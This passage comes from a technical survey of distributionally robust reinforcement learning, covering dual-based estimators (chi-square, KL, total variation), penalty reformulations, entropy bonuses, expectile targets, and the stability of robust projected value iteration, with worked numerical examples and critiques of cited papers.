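$$Z_1 \leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)Z_1 + \zeta_1(\tau - V(s'))_+^2, \qquad Z_2 \leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)Z_2 + \zeta_1(\tau - V(s'))_+,$$

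$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \zeta_2\big(1 - c\,Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}\big), \qquad Q \leftarrow (1-\zeta_3)Q + \zeta_3\big[r + \gamma(\tau - c\sqrt{Z_1})\big].$$

Liang and colleagues scale the chi-square distance differently, so a radius of 0.04 here is 0.02 in their notation. In the example, $Z_1$ settles near 650 if $\tau$ stays near 30. The averages are meaningful only if $\tau$ and $V$ barely change while the averages settle, so the step sizes shrink at different rates. In the grid-world experiment, the step sizes fell roughly as $t^{-0.6}$ for the moments, $t^{-0.8}$ for $\tau$ and $t^{-1}$ for $Q$.

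Liang and colleagues prove that all four quantities converge to the right values, but give no convergence rate. Mandal and colleagues object that the proof assumes a smoothness that the dual may lack. When $\tau$ falls to the lowest reachable value, both moments vanish and the ratio in the gradient becomes 0/0. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) obtains a rate of about $1/t$ with a modified algorithm, but only if the gradient in $\tau$ is strongly monotone, which requires further assumptions on the uncertainty set.

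The grid world has a goal with a reward of 5, a strip of water with a penalty of 1, and wind that moves the robot in a random direction with probability 0.5. After 3 million training steps, the robust policies took a longer route away from the water. They also did better than ordinary Q-learning when Liang and colleagues raised the wind probability, and even when it stayed at 0.5. The learned values approached the exact robust values about as fast as those of a method that estimates the whole transition model.

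Wang and Zou's R-contamination algorithm, by contrast, mostly behaved like ordinary Q-learning on this task and sometimes did worse. Liang and colleagues attribute this to excessive conservatism. A simpler explanation is that uniform contamination only lowers the discount factor, which makes the robot more short-sighted but gives it no particular reason to avoid water.

The moment averages depend on visiting the same pair many times, which never happens in a continuous space. For CartPole and LunarLander, two standard control tasks, Liang and colleagues replaced the tables for $Q$ and $\tau$ with networks and used two update speeds instead of three. They acknowledge that $\tau$ may then be suboptimal, which lowers the targets. Taking the root of an average over too few samples would raise them, so it is unclear whether the targets end up too high or too low. The policies performed about as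 well under perturbation as those from other robust methods, but one cannot tell from returns whether the targets matched the chi-square backup.

### A network for the dual variable

Robust fitted Q-iteration, or RFQI, avoids the root by using a total-variation ball. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, start from a fixed dataset of transitions and remove the minimum over all states by assuming a fail state, which pays nothing and has no exit. With non-negative rewards, the lowest value is then 0, and the worst-case mean is

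$$\max_{\tau\ge 0}\;(1-\rho)\tau - \mathbb{E}_p(\tau - V)_+ .$$

Solving this separately for every pair in a large dataset would be slow. However, choosing the best number for each pair gives the same total as choosing the best function $g(s,a)$ for all pairs at once. RFQI therefore trains $g$ by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[(g(s_i,a_i) - V(s_i'))_+ - (1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

and then regresses $Q$ on the targets $r_i + \gamma[(1-\rho)g(s_i,a_i) - (g(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i'))_+]$. It alternates between the two fits.

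The loss for $g$ is the quantile regression loss, and its minimiser is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the next-state value. A regression can find a quantile from one observation per input, just as it can find a mean, so single successors suffice. In the example with $\rho = 0.1$, the quantile is 10 and the bracketed terms are 9 and −1. Their average is 4, the correct worst case for that ball.

But the method works only if $g$ is smooth enough to pool neighbouring state-action pairs, because each pair usually occurs only once in a continuous dataset. A network flexible enough to memorise the data can set $g(s_i,a_i) = V(s_i')$. The terms then become 9 and 0, with an average of 4.5, and part of the plug-in bias returns. Every later method that learns a shared dual function also needs this smoothness. For RFQI, Panaganti and colleagues also prove near-optimality given adequate data coverage.

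A successor paper, *Model-Free Robust $\phi$-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024), replaces the hard radius with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of total variation and trains a dual function $g$ with values between 0 and $\lambda$. The next-state term in its target simplifies to $\min(g, V(s'))$. Because this term never decreases as $g$ increases, the constant $g = \lambda$ is optimal. The dual function therefore does not need to be trained, and the robust backup simply caps next-state values at $\lambda$.

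### Removing the root before sampling

Mandal and colleagues return to the chi-square ball and rewrite its dual so that one successor is enough. They use the identity

$$\sqrt z = \min_{u>0}\Big(\frac{z}{2u} + \frac u2\Big),$$

whose minimum is at $u = \sqrt z$. Substituting it into the dual gives

$$\max_{\tau,\;u>0}\;\; \tau - \frac c2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p(\tau - V)_+^2}{u} + u\right).$$

The expectation now enters linearly. In the example, with $\tau = 30$ and $u = \sqrt{650}$, a next state with value 0 gives $30 - 31 = -1$ and one with value 10 gives $30 - 21 = 9$, which average to exactly 4.

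The scale $u$ replaces the running average used in moment tracking. All state-action pairs share this function, so learning it does not require repeated visits to the same pair. When $\tau$ and $u$ are both linear in their parameters, the objective is jointly concave, and ordinary stochastic gradient steps can learn both together at the same speed. An error in either function can only lower the average target.

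The gradients contain $1/u$ and $1/u^2$, so they explode if $u$ approaches zero. Mandal and colleagues therefore impose a floor $u \ge \ell$ and prove that it lowers the worst-case value by at most $c\ell/2$. This bound can be very loose. For a deterministic transition with $\rho = 0.04$ and $\ell = 1$, it allows an error of 0.51, but the actual error, found by solving the maximisation by hand, is about 0.02. In the coin-flip example the floor causes no error, because the best $u$ is 25.5, which is above the floor. However, lowering the floor increases the gradient noise and the penalty for a poorly fitted $u$.

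In each block, the algorithm freezes the value function and learns $\tau$ and $u$, then also keeps these fixed while it regresses $Q$ on the resulting targets. The convergence proof for linear features also relies on this freezing.

Mandal and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid world with a cliff, where they could compute the exact robust answer. With probability $p = 0.1$, the robot's commanded move fails and it makes one of the other three instead. The reward is $-1$ for falling off the cliff, $1$ for reaching the goal, and $-0.01$ for every other step. With a chi-square radius of 0.1, the uncertainty set includes failure probabilities up to about 0.195. Each run used 6 million transitions from one unbroken trajectory, half of them for $\tau$ and $u$.

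The error in the learned $Q$ fell over training, and the final error was smaller with floors of 0.1 and 0.3 than with a floor of 1. The robust policy stayed away from the cliff. It performed worse than the ordinary policy near $p = 0.1$, but stayed closer to the exact robust policy's performance as failures became more frequent. This experiment is the best evidence in this section that an estimator solves its intended problem, because there is an exact solution to compare it with.

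Their second test used neural networks to swing a pendulum upright with torques of −2, 0 or 2. In training, an actuator fault reversed each non-zero torque with probability 0.1. The radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25. All methods started from the same network, trained for 150,000 steps of ordinary deep Q-learning, and then continued for 30 blocks of 3,000 new transitions each. Every block included 5,000 updates of the robust methods' auxiliary functions and 1,000 updates of $Q$.

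Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five random seeds and reported results on ten others, with 100 test episodes per seed. At a reversal probability of 0.25, the robust version with linear auxiliary functions beat ordinary deep Q-learning by 129 points of return (95% interval 95 to 164), and the version with separate auxiliary networks beat it by 125 (86 to 165). The differences were small at reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05.

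The paired design makes the gain credible, but the task suits the method unusually well. Each non-zero torque leads to one of two successor states, and the test changes only their probabilities, which is the only kind of change a chi-square ball covers. Changing the pendulum's mass would lead to new successor states, and the ball excludes such dynamics. The experiment also included no other robust algorithm for comparison.

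### KL duals in continuous control

Methods that choose among a few actions do not carry over directly to robots with continuous torques. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. DR-SAC uses a KL ball as its uncertainty set and learns from a fixed dataset, which has only one next state for each state-action pair.

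Their solution is to generate the missing successors. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce samples resembling its training data, takes a state and action and outputs $m$ plausible next states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_m$. A second network outputs the dual variable $\eta(s,a)$, and the target becomes

$$r + \gamma\Big[-\eta \log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-V(\tilde s_i)/\eta}\Big) - \eta\rho\Big].$$

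Each training step updates the autoencoder, generates successors, improves $\eta$, and then updates the critic and actor much as SAC does.

Learning one function for $\eta$ took less than 2% of the training time of solving for $\eta$ separately for each pair, and robustness was similar. It was also much faster than RFQI, as these training times in minutes show.

| Method | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
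|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

RFQI needed 1,000 gradient steps to refit its dual function at each update, while DR-SAC needed 5. The quantile loss is probably the reason, since it is piecewise linear and its sample gradients do not shrink near the minimum.

When Cui and colleagues changed the engine power in LunarLander by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240 and every other method fell below 180. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DR-SAC's average reward stayed above 6,300 as joint damping varied by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950. Their headline figure, 9.8 times SAC's reward, comes from a 30% cut in LunarLander's engine power. This ratio is not very informative, because LunarLander's rewards can be close to zero or negative. The comparison with RFQI is not very informative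 either, because RFQI did badly on two tasks even without perturbations, and Cui and colleagues suspect this is due to a mismatch with their datasets.

The adversary reweights next states generated by the autoencoder. Pendulum and HalfCheetah have deterministic physics, so any spread among these states must come from the autoencoder's noise and errors. The radius sets how strong the resulting perturbation is, but the designer does not choose its shape. Cui and colleagues found that changing the size of the autoencoder's internal code from 5 to 20 did not hurt robustness on the pendulum. This is reassuring in practice, but it does not show that the spread resembles any real uncertainty. Replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model gave similar robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train, while normalising flows, another type of generative model, were unstable.

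In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) add a KL dual network to SAC, PPO and DDPG. The discounted sum of the dual variable along worst-case trajectories equals the rate at which the robust value falls as the radius grows. Their method starts with a small radius and enlarges it more slowly when this rate is high.

The table shows average returns for the PPO versions over five seeds, with each physics parameter multiplied by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1.

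| Task | PPO | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| Walker2d | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Hopper | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Humanoid | 133 | 132 | 216 |

A fixed radius was no better than ordinary PPO on two tasks and far worse on the other two. The adaptive version had the highest average on all four, though with wide error margins on some. Part of its advantage may come from solving an easier problem, because its radius settles below the target whenever the average dual variable is positive. This follows from setting the change in the update rule to zero.

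As listed, Satheesh and colleagues' algorithm samples ordinary transitions, each with one successor state, and includes no separate estimator for the expectation inside the logarithm of the KL dual. If an implementation estimates the dual from that single successor, the result is $V(s') - \eta\rho$. Training then pushes $\eta$ towards zero, which moves the target back towards the ordinary, non-robust target.

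### Two practical shortcuts

A learner can avoid duals by using a short list of simulators. Robust MPO, which Mankowitz and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on the actor-critic algorithm MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation). At each backup, it takes the minimum next-state value across a few simulators with different physical parameters. If the simulators are deterministic, one step in each gives the exact worst case over the list, and the computation required is proportional to the number of simulators.

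When the simulators are random, taking the minimum over sampled successors biases the estimate in the opposite direction from the plug-in estimate. Suppose three identical simulators each lead to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The true worst-case mean is 5. But if each supplies one independent successor, the lowest of the three is worth 10 only one time in eight, so the minimum averages 1.25. Averaging several successors within each simulator before taking the minimum reduces this error, and so does giving all the simulators the same random numbers. Neither helps when a bad parameter value falls between two entries in the list of simulators. The backup can also pick a different simulator in every state, which makes it too cautious, as in the example of the drone whose payload changes in mid-flight.

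R-contamination and total-variation balls require the lowest value over all states. The other shortcut replaces it with the lowest value in the current minibatch, the small random sample of transitions used in each gradient step. This takes almost no computation, but it can only overestimate the minimum over all states, so it makes the adversary too weak.

The smaller the minibatch, the more the estimate overstates the worst-case value. In the previous section's example, a remote state worth −20 lowered the worst-case mean from 7.6 to 5.4 under a total-variation ball. If such states make up 0.1% of the data, a minibatch of 256 contains none of them 77% of the time, and the average estimate is about 7.1. A minibatch of 1,024 contains none of them 36% of the time, and the average estimate is about 6.2. Minibatch size, which engineers usually choose for speed, would then determine how robust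 the policy is. Where rewards have a known lower bound, using the lowest possible value removes this dependence, but it is more pessimistic if no real state is that bad.

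## Replacing the worst-case search with a penalty

The estimators in the previous section all search for the worst case, whether over a dual variable, a batch of successors or a list of simulators. For some uncertainty sets, the solution to this search is already known, so the worst-case backup becomes an ordinary backup minus a penalty. Training then takes about as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning. However, some of these penalties are so simple that they don't change the policy.

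### Contamination as a shorter discount

Uniform R-contamination, as shown earlier, changes the policy only by shortening the discount. If rewards are never negative and the adversary can use a fail state like the one in RFQI, the term $R \min V$ is also zero, and the whole backup is

$$r + \gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_p V(s').$$

Both the values and the policy now match those under the lower discount factor. In the earlier example, where contamination of 0.1 lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.891, a reward 20 steps away keeps 10% of its undiscounted value instead of about 82%.

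Such a set has very little structure. At every step, the adversary ends all future reward with probability 0.1, no matter how dangerous the state is or whether the action depends on uncertain physics. A discount of 0.9 with contamination of 0.01 also gives an effective discount of 0.891, so serious doubt about the dynamics has the same effect on the learner as heavier discounting.

The formula also depends on the sign of the rewards. If the reward is -1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, then 0 is the best possible value, and the same backup models a 10% chance of moving straight to the goal.

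Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, used this target to train teams of controllers for heating and cooling buildings, then changed the climate and season. The table shows normalised returns, with standard errors over five runs, for three ways of combining the controllers' values into a team value.

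| Combination method | Ordinary | Contamination | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.627 ± 0.049 |
| QMIX | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.520 ± 0.048 |
| QTRAN | 0.654 ± 0.066 | 0.682 ± 0.026 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |

The contamination column shows the effect of a shorter discount alone, which is a clear gain only for VDN. Total variation, which does depend on the value function, has the highest average in every row. Qu and colleagues chose the size of the set by testing on two altered environments, so part of the gain may come from tuning the discount on conditions similar to those in the final test.

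### Norm balls and twice regularised MDPs

A penalty can also depend on the value function. Write the adversary's distribution as $q = p + u$, with $\lVert u\rVert_2 \le \rho$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_{s'} u(s')V(s')$ is never below $-\rho\lVert V\rVert_2$, and it reaches this bound when $u$ points directly against $V$. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, used this kind of duality to turn robust planning into regularised planning. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to learning from samples. For a state-rectangular set, the quantity to subtract from the ordinary backup of a policy $\pi$ at state $s$ is

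$$\lVert \pi_s\rVert_2\,\big(\alpha^r + \gamma\,\alpha^P\lVert V\rVert_2\big),$$

where $\alpha^r$ and $\alpha^P$ are the radii for rewards and transitions, and $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities. The name "twice regularised" refers to the penalties on the policy and on the value function.

The equivalence is exact for the set as defined, but that set includes impossible dynamics. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* that $u$ need not sum to zero, so the probabilities may not sum to one. If every state is worth 10, no valid change in the dynamics can alter the expected next value, yet the formula still subtracts a positive amount. Requiring $u$ to sum to zero replaces $\lVert V\rVert$ with the spread of $V$, as in the p-norm formula given earlier, and makes the penalty in this example zero.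 The radius must still be small enough to keep every probability non-negative.

Derman and colleagues need a stricter limit for their operator to contract, with the transition radius below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ for $n$ states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,000 states, this limit is about 0.0001, so the adversary can move less than 0.01% of the probability from one state to another. Using the 1-norm removes the dependence on $n$, but the adversary can still move only about 0.5%.

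The penalty takes much less computation than the worst-case search. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an optimiser solving each inner problem. Kumar and colleagues found that, with 100 states and 20 actions, the closed forms for three common norms took 1.1 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary value iteration, while linear programming took 16,714 times as long. However, the optimiser and linear programming are slow general-purpose solvers, and specialised solvers for the 1-norm add only a logarithmic factor.

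The policy norm can change decisions even when the radius is the same everywhere. Under state rectangularity, the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state, so mixing actions forces it to spread that budget. Suppose two actions have ordinary backups of 8.5 and 8.2, and the bracketed term is 1. The optimal policy given by the formula of Kumar and colleagues chooses the better action about 61% of the time. If the bracketed term is 0.3 or less, the policy always chooses it.

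Under state-action rectangularity, the policy norm disappears, and a uniform radius cannot change the optimal policy, as with the p-norm balls. This is a problem for Derman and colleagues' deep version, which adds the penalty to double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning. They estimated $\lVert V\rVert$ from a batch of stored states and subtracted the same penalty from every target in the batch. They trained on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, where the return depends only on how long the episode lasts. Subtracting a constant at each step does not change the best policy in these tasks, unless the constant exceeds CartPole's reward of 1 per step.

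Still, the penalised networks were more robust than ordinary ones in most tests. The training process probably explains this, because the stated objective has the same solution as the ordinary one. In MountainCar, the penalised network did better even in the unperturbed simulator, and it tolerated changes in gravity better than the network trained with an explicit inner minimisation. These two networks should have performed alike if they had solved the same robust problem.

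An update with the penalty took 0.83 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 for explicit minimisation and 0.25 for ordinary double DQN. But the norm as defined sums over the batch, so making the batch four times as large roughly doubles the penalty.

One remedy is to restrict the adversary to next states reachable from the current one. Kumar and colleagues cover this case, in which the penalty varies from state to state because it measures the spread of values across those reachable states. A deep learner would again need several next states, or a model, to estimate that spread.

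### Measuring distance through the critic's features

Zhou and colleagues avoid sums over all states by defining the distance between distributions through the critic's own features. An integral probability metric measures how far two distributions can disagree about the average of a test function:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f\big).$$

Take a linear critic $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$ whose first feature is always 1, so $w_1$ is the bias term. The test functions are $f(s) = \phi(s)^\top \xi$ with $\lVert\xi\rVert_2 \le 1$. The distance is then the length of the difference between the average feature vectors under $p$ and $q$.

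Let $m = \mathbb{E}_q\phi - \mathbb{E}_p\phi$ be that difference. Its first entry is 0, because both distributions sum to one, so the bias plays no part and

$$\mathbb{E}_q V = \mathbb{E}_p V + m_{2:d}^\top w_{2:d} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p V - \rho\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert_2 .$$

If the adversary can shift the average features in any direction, it reaches this bound by moving them directly against the weights. The sampled backup is therefore

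$$r + \gamma V(s') - \gamma\rho\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert_2 .$$

One sampled successor state is enough for an unbiased estimate, because the penalty does not depend on the sample. The formula also gives a non-zero penalty in a deterministic simulator, where KL and chi-square balls contain only one model.

In the recurring example with states worth 10 and 2, let the second feature be 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The weights are then 2 and 8. With a nominal probability of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, the penalty gives the correct worst-case mean, $8.4 - 0.1\times 8 = 7.6$.

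The derivation assumes that for every small shift in the features, some $q$ produces it. Zhou and colleagues guarantee this with the relaxation also used for p-norm balls, which allows negative entries in $q$ as long as all the entries sum to one. This again causes problems when a nominal probability is zero. If an action leads to the bad state with certainty, the formula gives $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, which is lower than the value of either state. This result corresponds to a probability of 1.1 for the bad state and −0.1 for the good one.

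A uniform radius causes the same problem here as it does for norm balls. In a task without episode endings, a linear critic can absorb the whole penalty by lowering its bias by $\gamma\rho\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert/(1-\gamma)$, while its other weights converge to the same values as in ordinary learning. The estimated advantage of one action over another is also unchanged, so the actor gets the same training signal as in non-robust training, even though the backup is correct for its uncertainty set.

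For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues apply a similar penalty to every weight except the final bias. This penalty no longer corresponds to an uncertainty set, because a worst-case expectation can depend only on the values the network outputs, while the norm of the weights also depends on how the network represents those values. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 8 computes the same function as one with weights of 4 and 2. The norms are about 8.1 and 4.5, so the penalty gives two different worst-case estimates for the same value function.

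The penalty may not regularise the network either. The published algorithm computes it from the previous iteration's weights and includes it in the target, so it lowers all targets equally and does not directly push the current weights towards zero. The radius in the robot simulations was also only 0.00001. The robustness that Zhou and colleagues report for this version is therefore weak evidence about the metric-based set. Penalising only the last layer, with the last hidden layer's outputs as the features, would be closer to the derivation, but the uncertainty set would then change whenever training changed those features.

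A constant penalty has a clearer role when the policy must meet a fixed limit. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add the same term to estimated costs, again using all the network's weights except the last bias. Raising the estimated cost leaves less room below the limit, so the penalty acts as a safety margin. Their method was the only one to satisfy the constraint in a CartPole test, but they do not derive the size of the margin from a set of dynamics.

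### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes SAC, adds a bonus for random action choices. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves two results about it, one about rewards and a much weaker one about dynamics.

A single decision shows how the reward result works. Let an adversary lower the reward of each action $a$ by $z(a)$, where a negative $z(a)$ raises it, subject to $\log\sum_a e^{z(a)} \le \log|A|$ for $|A|$ actions. The worst expected reward of a policy is then

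$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal H(\pi) - \log |A|,$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is the entropy. With two actions, the adversary can take $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from a policy that always makes the same choice and nothing from one that flips a fair coin. Apart from the constant, this is the maximum-entropy objective.

Eysenbach and Levine prove the equivalence for whole trajectories, with a set of rewards that depends on the policy. Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that any robust-reward problem has a maximum-entropy counterpart. The counterpart's reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so constructing it requires solving the robust problem first.

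For uncertain dynamics, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and it requires training on a different reward. For episodes of $T$ steps and a positive reward $r$, the training reward is

$$\bar r = \frac1T\log r(s,a) + \mathcal H[s'|s,a].$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which is hard to estimate unless the noise is the same everywhere. This entropy must also be finite, which rules out a deterministic simulator with continuous states. The set of dynamics depends on the policy and grows with the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine leave open how this set relates to the usual KL balls.

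Ordinary SAC trains on the original reward $R$. With constant noise, the theorem's robust guarantee then applies to a reward proportional to $e^{TR}$, where $T$ is the episode length. In a 1,000-step episode, adding 0.01 to $R$ at one step multiplies that reward by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Few designers would choose that objective, so the theorem gives little assurance about the worst-case value of the reward they chose.

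The experiments support a more modest claim, that maximum-entropy training can make a policy robust to some disturbances. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst displacement of the hole. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both almost always succeeded when the displacement was small, but only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm. It had learned several routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. In a puck-pushing task, only the largest entropy bonus protected against larger shoves.

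Having several routes helps when a disturbance blocks one of them, but may not when it affects them all. Zhou and colleagues found that SAC performed well with changed gravity in a hopping task but poorly with stiffer leg joints.

### Expectile targets

An expectile is a pessimistic average that a critic can learn by changing its loss function. For a random next value $X$ and a level $\alpha$ below one half, it is the number $m$ that minimises

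$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\alpha - \mathbf 1\{X<m\}|\,(X-m)^2\,\big].$$

Outcomes below $m$ have weight $1-\alpha$, and those above it have weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the result is the ordinary mean. In the recurring example, the nominal mean is 8.4, and an $\alpha$ of about 0.37 lowers the result to 7.6.

This target does correspond to an exact uncertainty set. The adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by a different factor, as long as the largest factor is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the smallest. At $\alpha = 0.37$, this limit is about 1.7. The reduction is larger where next values vary more, so unlike a constant penalty, it can change which action looks best. The learner needs only one successor per update and no dual network, but it must still pool similar state-action pairs.

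Like the KL and chi-square balls, this set only reweights outcomes that the simulator produces. In a deterministic simulator, the expectile equals the mean. Any pessimism must then come from random actions, changing training targets or critic errors, none of which reflects uncertainty about the physics.

Like the radius it replaces, the level $\alpha$ has to be chosen. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) automates the choice with AutoExpectRL, which trains critics and actors at four levels. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns the best of several options, selects the level whose actor will control the system. After the episode, it adjusts that level's weight according to how much the return rose or fell since the previous episode. The method therefore favors the level of pessimism that helps most during training. If all training takes place in the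 nominal simulator, that level is not guaranteed to cover any particular error in the dynamics.

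## Keeping a robust value function stable under function approximation

The previous two sections covered how to compute the target of a single worst-case backup accurately. Learning repeats that backup many times. With function approximation, it also fits a function from a limited class to each result and uses the fitted values in the next backup. If fitting enlarges errors faster than discounting shrinks them, the values diverge even when every target is exact.

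### Two norms that do not match

Suppose the learner wants the worst-case value of a fixed policy $\pi$. The operator to apply is

$$(T^\pi V)(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,\pi(s))}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s'),$$

which is the robust Bellman operator without the maximum over actions. With linear features, the learner can represent only values of the form $\Phi w$, where each row of the matrix $\Phi$ holds the features of one state. The least-squares projection $\Pi$ measures closeness by

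$$\lVert x\rVert_d^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,x(s)^2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time that the training data spend in state $s$. The combination $\Pi T^\pi$ is the projected robust Bellman operator.

As shown earlier, the backup shrinks the largest gap between two tables by the factor $\gamma$. Projection can enlarge that gap, because a least-squares fit follows the common states and may fit a rare one badly. In the weighted norm, projection is orthogonal and never enlarges the distance between two tables, but the backup can. The adversary may send the system from common states to a rare one, where a large error has little weight in the norm, and the backup then carries that error into the values of the common states.

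A small example shows both effects. Two states have features 1 and 2, so a single weight $w$ gives them the values $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and $w=0$ represents them exactly. From either state, the simulator moves to the first state with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. The projection weights the two states by the same numbers, 0.9 and 0.1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the uncertainty set is R-contamination.

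If $w$ is negative, the second state has the lowest value, and the worst-case mean is

$$(1-R)(0.9w + 0.1\cdot 2w) + R\cdot 2w = (1.1+0.9R)\,w .$$

Both states receive this number times 0.99. The least-squares fit then multiplies it by $(0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 2)/(0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 4) = 1.1/1.3$, so

$$w_{k+1} = 0.99\cdot\tfrac{1.1}{1.3}\,(1.1+0.9R)\,w_k \approx 0.838\,(1.1+0.9R)\,w_k .$$

Without contamination, the factor is 0.92 and the weight shrinks to zero. The factor exceeds 1 when $R$ is above about 0.104. At $R = 0.2$ it is 1.072, and a starting weight of −1 grows to about −1,070 after 100 rounds. One round at $R = 0.2$ proceeds as follows.

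| | Values of the two states | Largest absolute value | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1, −2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| After the backup | −1.27, −1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| After the projection | −1.07, −2.14 | 2.14 | 1.22 |

Each step shrinks one norm and enlarges the other, but both are larger after a full round. A positive weight would shrink at any $R$, because it would give the first state the lowest value. The outcome therefore depends on the initial weight, which cannot happen with a linear operator.

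### The dominance condition

Ordinary projected value iteration avoids this problem if the data come from the policy being evaluated. Let $\hat P(s'|s)$ be the transition probabilities behind the data. Averaging errors under $\hat P$ cannot increase their $d$-weighted norm, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares and one step of $\hat P$ leaves the long-run state distribution $d$ unchanged. Discounting then makes the backup a contraction. When an adversary picks the transitions, $d$ no longer matches the distribution of states they lead to. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, therefore call all robust methods necessarily off-policy, even when the actions in the data come from the policy being evaluated.

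Tamar and colleagues restore the contraction by limiting the adversary. They require a constant $\beta<1$ such that

$$\gamma\,p(s') \le \beta\,\hat P(s'|s)$$

for every pair of states and every allowed distribution $p$. The proof compares two tables $V$ and $W$ at one state $s$. Suppose that $V$ has the larger backup there, and let $p$ be the worst distribution for $W$. The worst-case average of $V$ is at most its average under $p$, so

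$$0\le (T^\pi V)(s) - (T^\pi W)(s) \le \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,|V(s')-W(s')| \le \beta\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s)\,|V(s')-W(s')| .$$

The same bound holds with $V$ and $W$ exchanged. It no longer involves the adversary's distribution, only an average under $\hat P$, which cannot increase the weighted norm. The backup therefore contracts by $\beta$ in that norm, and still does when followed by projection. The projected backup has a unique fixed point, whose distance from the true robust value is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the error of the best representable approximation.

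The condition is very restrictive for long horizons. In a task without terminal states, summing both sides over next states gives $\gamma\le\beta$, so $\beta$ must lie between $\gamma$ and 1. At a discount of 0.99, no allowed probability can exceed the exploration probability by more than about 1%, and the error multiplier is at least 100. The strongest adversary within this limit can only remove the best 1% of next-state outcomes and average the rest. In the recurring example, with states worth 10 and 2, this lowers the mean from 8.4 to about 8.38, while the original uncertainty set lowered it to 7.6. That set raised the bad state's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, which the condition permits only at discounts below two thirds.

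Exploration makes the condition even harder to satisfy. If the data-gathering policy takes $\pi$'s action only half the time, and the other actions lead to different states, $\pi$'s next states have only half their usual probability under $\hat P$. The condition then fails at any discount of 0.5 or more, even with no uncertainty about the dynamics.

Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may seem restrictive and know of no way to relax it for general features. They also show that repeated projected backups can diverge when the assumption fails at a single state, even if the learner stores that state's value exactly. Only transitions to terminal states are exempt, because the value of a terminal state is zero by definition and so contains no error.

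### Robust projected value iteration

Where the condition holds, repeating the projected backup finds the fixed point. From a trajectory of $N$ steps, robust projected value iteration computes

$$w_{k+1} = \Big(\sum_t \phi(s_t)\phi(s_t)^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big[r_t + \gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s_t,a_t)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\phi(s')^\top w_k\Big].$$

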